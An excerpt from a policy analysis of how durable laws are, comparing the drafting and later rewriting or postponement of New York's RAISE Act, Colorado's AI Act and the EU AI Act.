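The best-known evidence on American statutes weighs against Representatives Obernolte and Trahan's argument that an AI law must be bipartisan to last. *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan, 2008) studied which significant federal laws Congress later amended. It found that laws written by diverse coalitions were less durable than those written by strong, unified ones. Congress was more likely to amend a law if different parties had shared control of the government when it was enacted, or if the House and Senate had been far apart ideologically. Maltzman and Shipan attribute this to a unified majority's ability to write its preferences into law in a way that protects them from later change.

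Supporters of private drafting value closed talks because they help opponents reach a deal, but Congress tends to reopen laws based on deals between opponents. The same would be true of a deal reached in public. Maltzman and Shipan measured the political makeup of the coalition, not the openness of the drafting, and they counted amendments that strengthened a law as well as those that weakened it. A sponsor in a divided Congress can't choose a unified coalition, so her alternative to a law that Congress may well reopen is usually no law.

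*How long do policy changes matter* suggests that enacting a policy, even narrowly, gives it a lasting advantage. It compares state referendums since 1900 that passed or failed by no more than 2.5 percentage points. A hundred years later, just under 80% of the policies that had narrowly passed were in place, against just under 40% of those that had narrowly failed. Many of the failed policies passed within the first few decades, which suggests that defeat is often temporary. The text was public in every referendum, so the comparison can't measure the effect of publication.

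### Three AI laws that changed early

AI laws have fared worse so far. New York, Colorado and the European Union each rewrote or postponed one before the disputed duties took effect.

Sponsors introduced New York's RAISE Act in March 2025, and the legislature passed it that June after amending it in public. The bill would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to act, and technology companies lobbied her to veto or weaken it. In December she signed it on condition that legislators pass agreed changes in the next session, as New York governors often do. The changes replaced much of the text with language modeled on California's SB 53. They removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. They also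 created a state office to oversee developers.

The governor's staff and the sponsors negotiated this rewrite without a public draft for people to comment on. The legislature voted on the changes in public in 2026, but by then both sides were committed to them. Bills that become law in New York thus go through a private stage after the public one, and the RAISE Act lost its strongest provision during that private stage.

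Colorado's law, which concerned algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending rather than frontier safety, was public for a much shorter time before enactment. Its sponsors introduced it in April 2024, and the legislature passed it about four weeks later. Governor Jared Polis signed it that May but asked legislators to improve it before it took effect in February 2026. An attempt to amend it failed in 2025. In a special session that August, legislators, technology companies and consumer advocates could not agree on who should be liable when a system discriminated, so the legislature only postponed the law to June 2026. A working group that Polis had convened then negotiated a replacement and published its proposal, and the legislature enacted a new law in spring 2026.

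Most of the argument over the Colorado law therefore took place after enactment. A longer public process might have exposed the dispute over liability earlier. It might also have killed the bill, since the same people could not settle the dispute in the two years after the law was enacted. The speed of the first vote helped the bill pass but made the law less durable.

The EU AI Act had the longest public history of the three. The European Commission consulted on a white paper in 2020 and published its proposal in April 2021. The European Parliament and the member states then each published their positions, and their negotiators settled the final terms in closed meetings that ended in December 2023. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the Act through the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU technology law. Before doing so, it invited comments for about four weeks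 on a description of its plans but did not share a draft, and it did not prepare a full impact assessment. The press published a leaked draft shortly before the Commission released the official proposal.

The Omnibus came into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply. It postponed those duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate. It did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, which the code of practice explains. Lawmakers also used the Omnibus to strengthen one part of the Act by banning apps that generate fake nude images of people.

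| Law | Original drafting | Later change | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | Three months in the legislature, with public amendments | Private talks between the governor and sponsors, then a public vote | Ban on releasing dangerous models removed, fines cut |
| Colorado's AI Act | About four weeks in the legislature | Public special session, then a working group that published its proposal | Delay, then a less onerous law |
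| EU AI Act | Over three years, public drafts with closed final talks | Short consultation without a text, then the normal legislative process | High-risk duties postponed, one new ban |

Three laws are too few to establish a pattern, but the law drafted most openly and the one drafted most quickly were both later changed. The delay between enactment and effect may matter more than the drafting process. Before a law takes effect, companies have not yet spent money on complying with it and nobody has benefited from it, so legislators lose little by postponing it. Frontier AI laws that leave their details to an agency will usually need such a delay.

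### Where the losers go next

New York is the clearest example of opponents doing better in a quieter setting after losing in an open one. California's SB 1047 is a partial example, because its opponents lost every recorded vote before the governor vetoed the bill, but much of their campaign to persuade him was public. In Colorado, opponents fought the law mainly in open legislative sessions. The campaign to delay the EU Act was also largely public. In July 2025, the heads of dozens of European companies published a letter asking for a two-year pause. The Commission also had its own reason for delay, because the technical standards that companies needed to comply were late.

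Opponents seem to go wherever somebody can still change the result, whether in public or in private. The companies and states in the smog case went to court, which is one of the most public parts of government. These cases show that a public win doesn't bind a governor who took no part in the process. They aren't evidence that openness drives opponents to work in private, because opponents would have had the same options if the original drafting had been private.

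A sponsor can reduce that risk by finding out early what the governor would sign. SB 53 had this advantage because Scott Wiener added its main duties after Governor Newsom's expert group had published its report. New York's sponsors passed a stronger bill without first agreeing on terms with Governor Hochul, so they had to negotiate afterwards. By then she could veto the whole bill, and the public could no longer see which clauses the sponsors were giving up.
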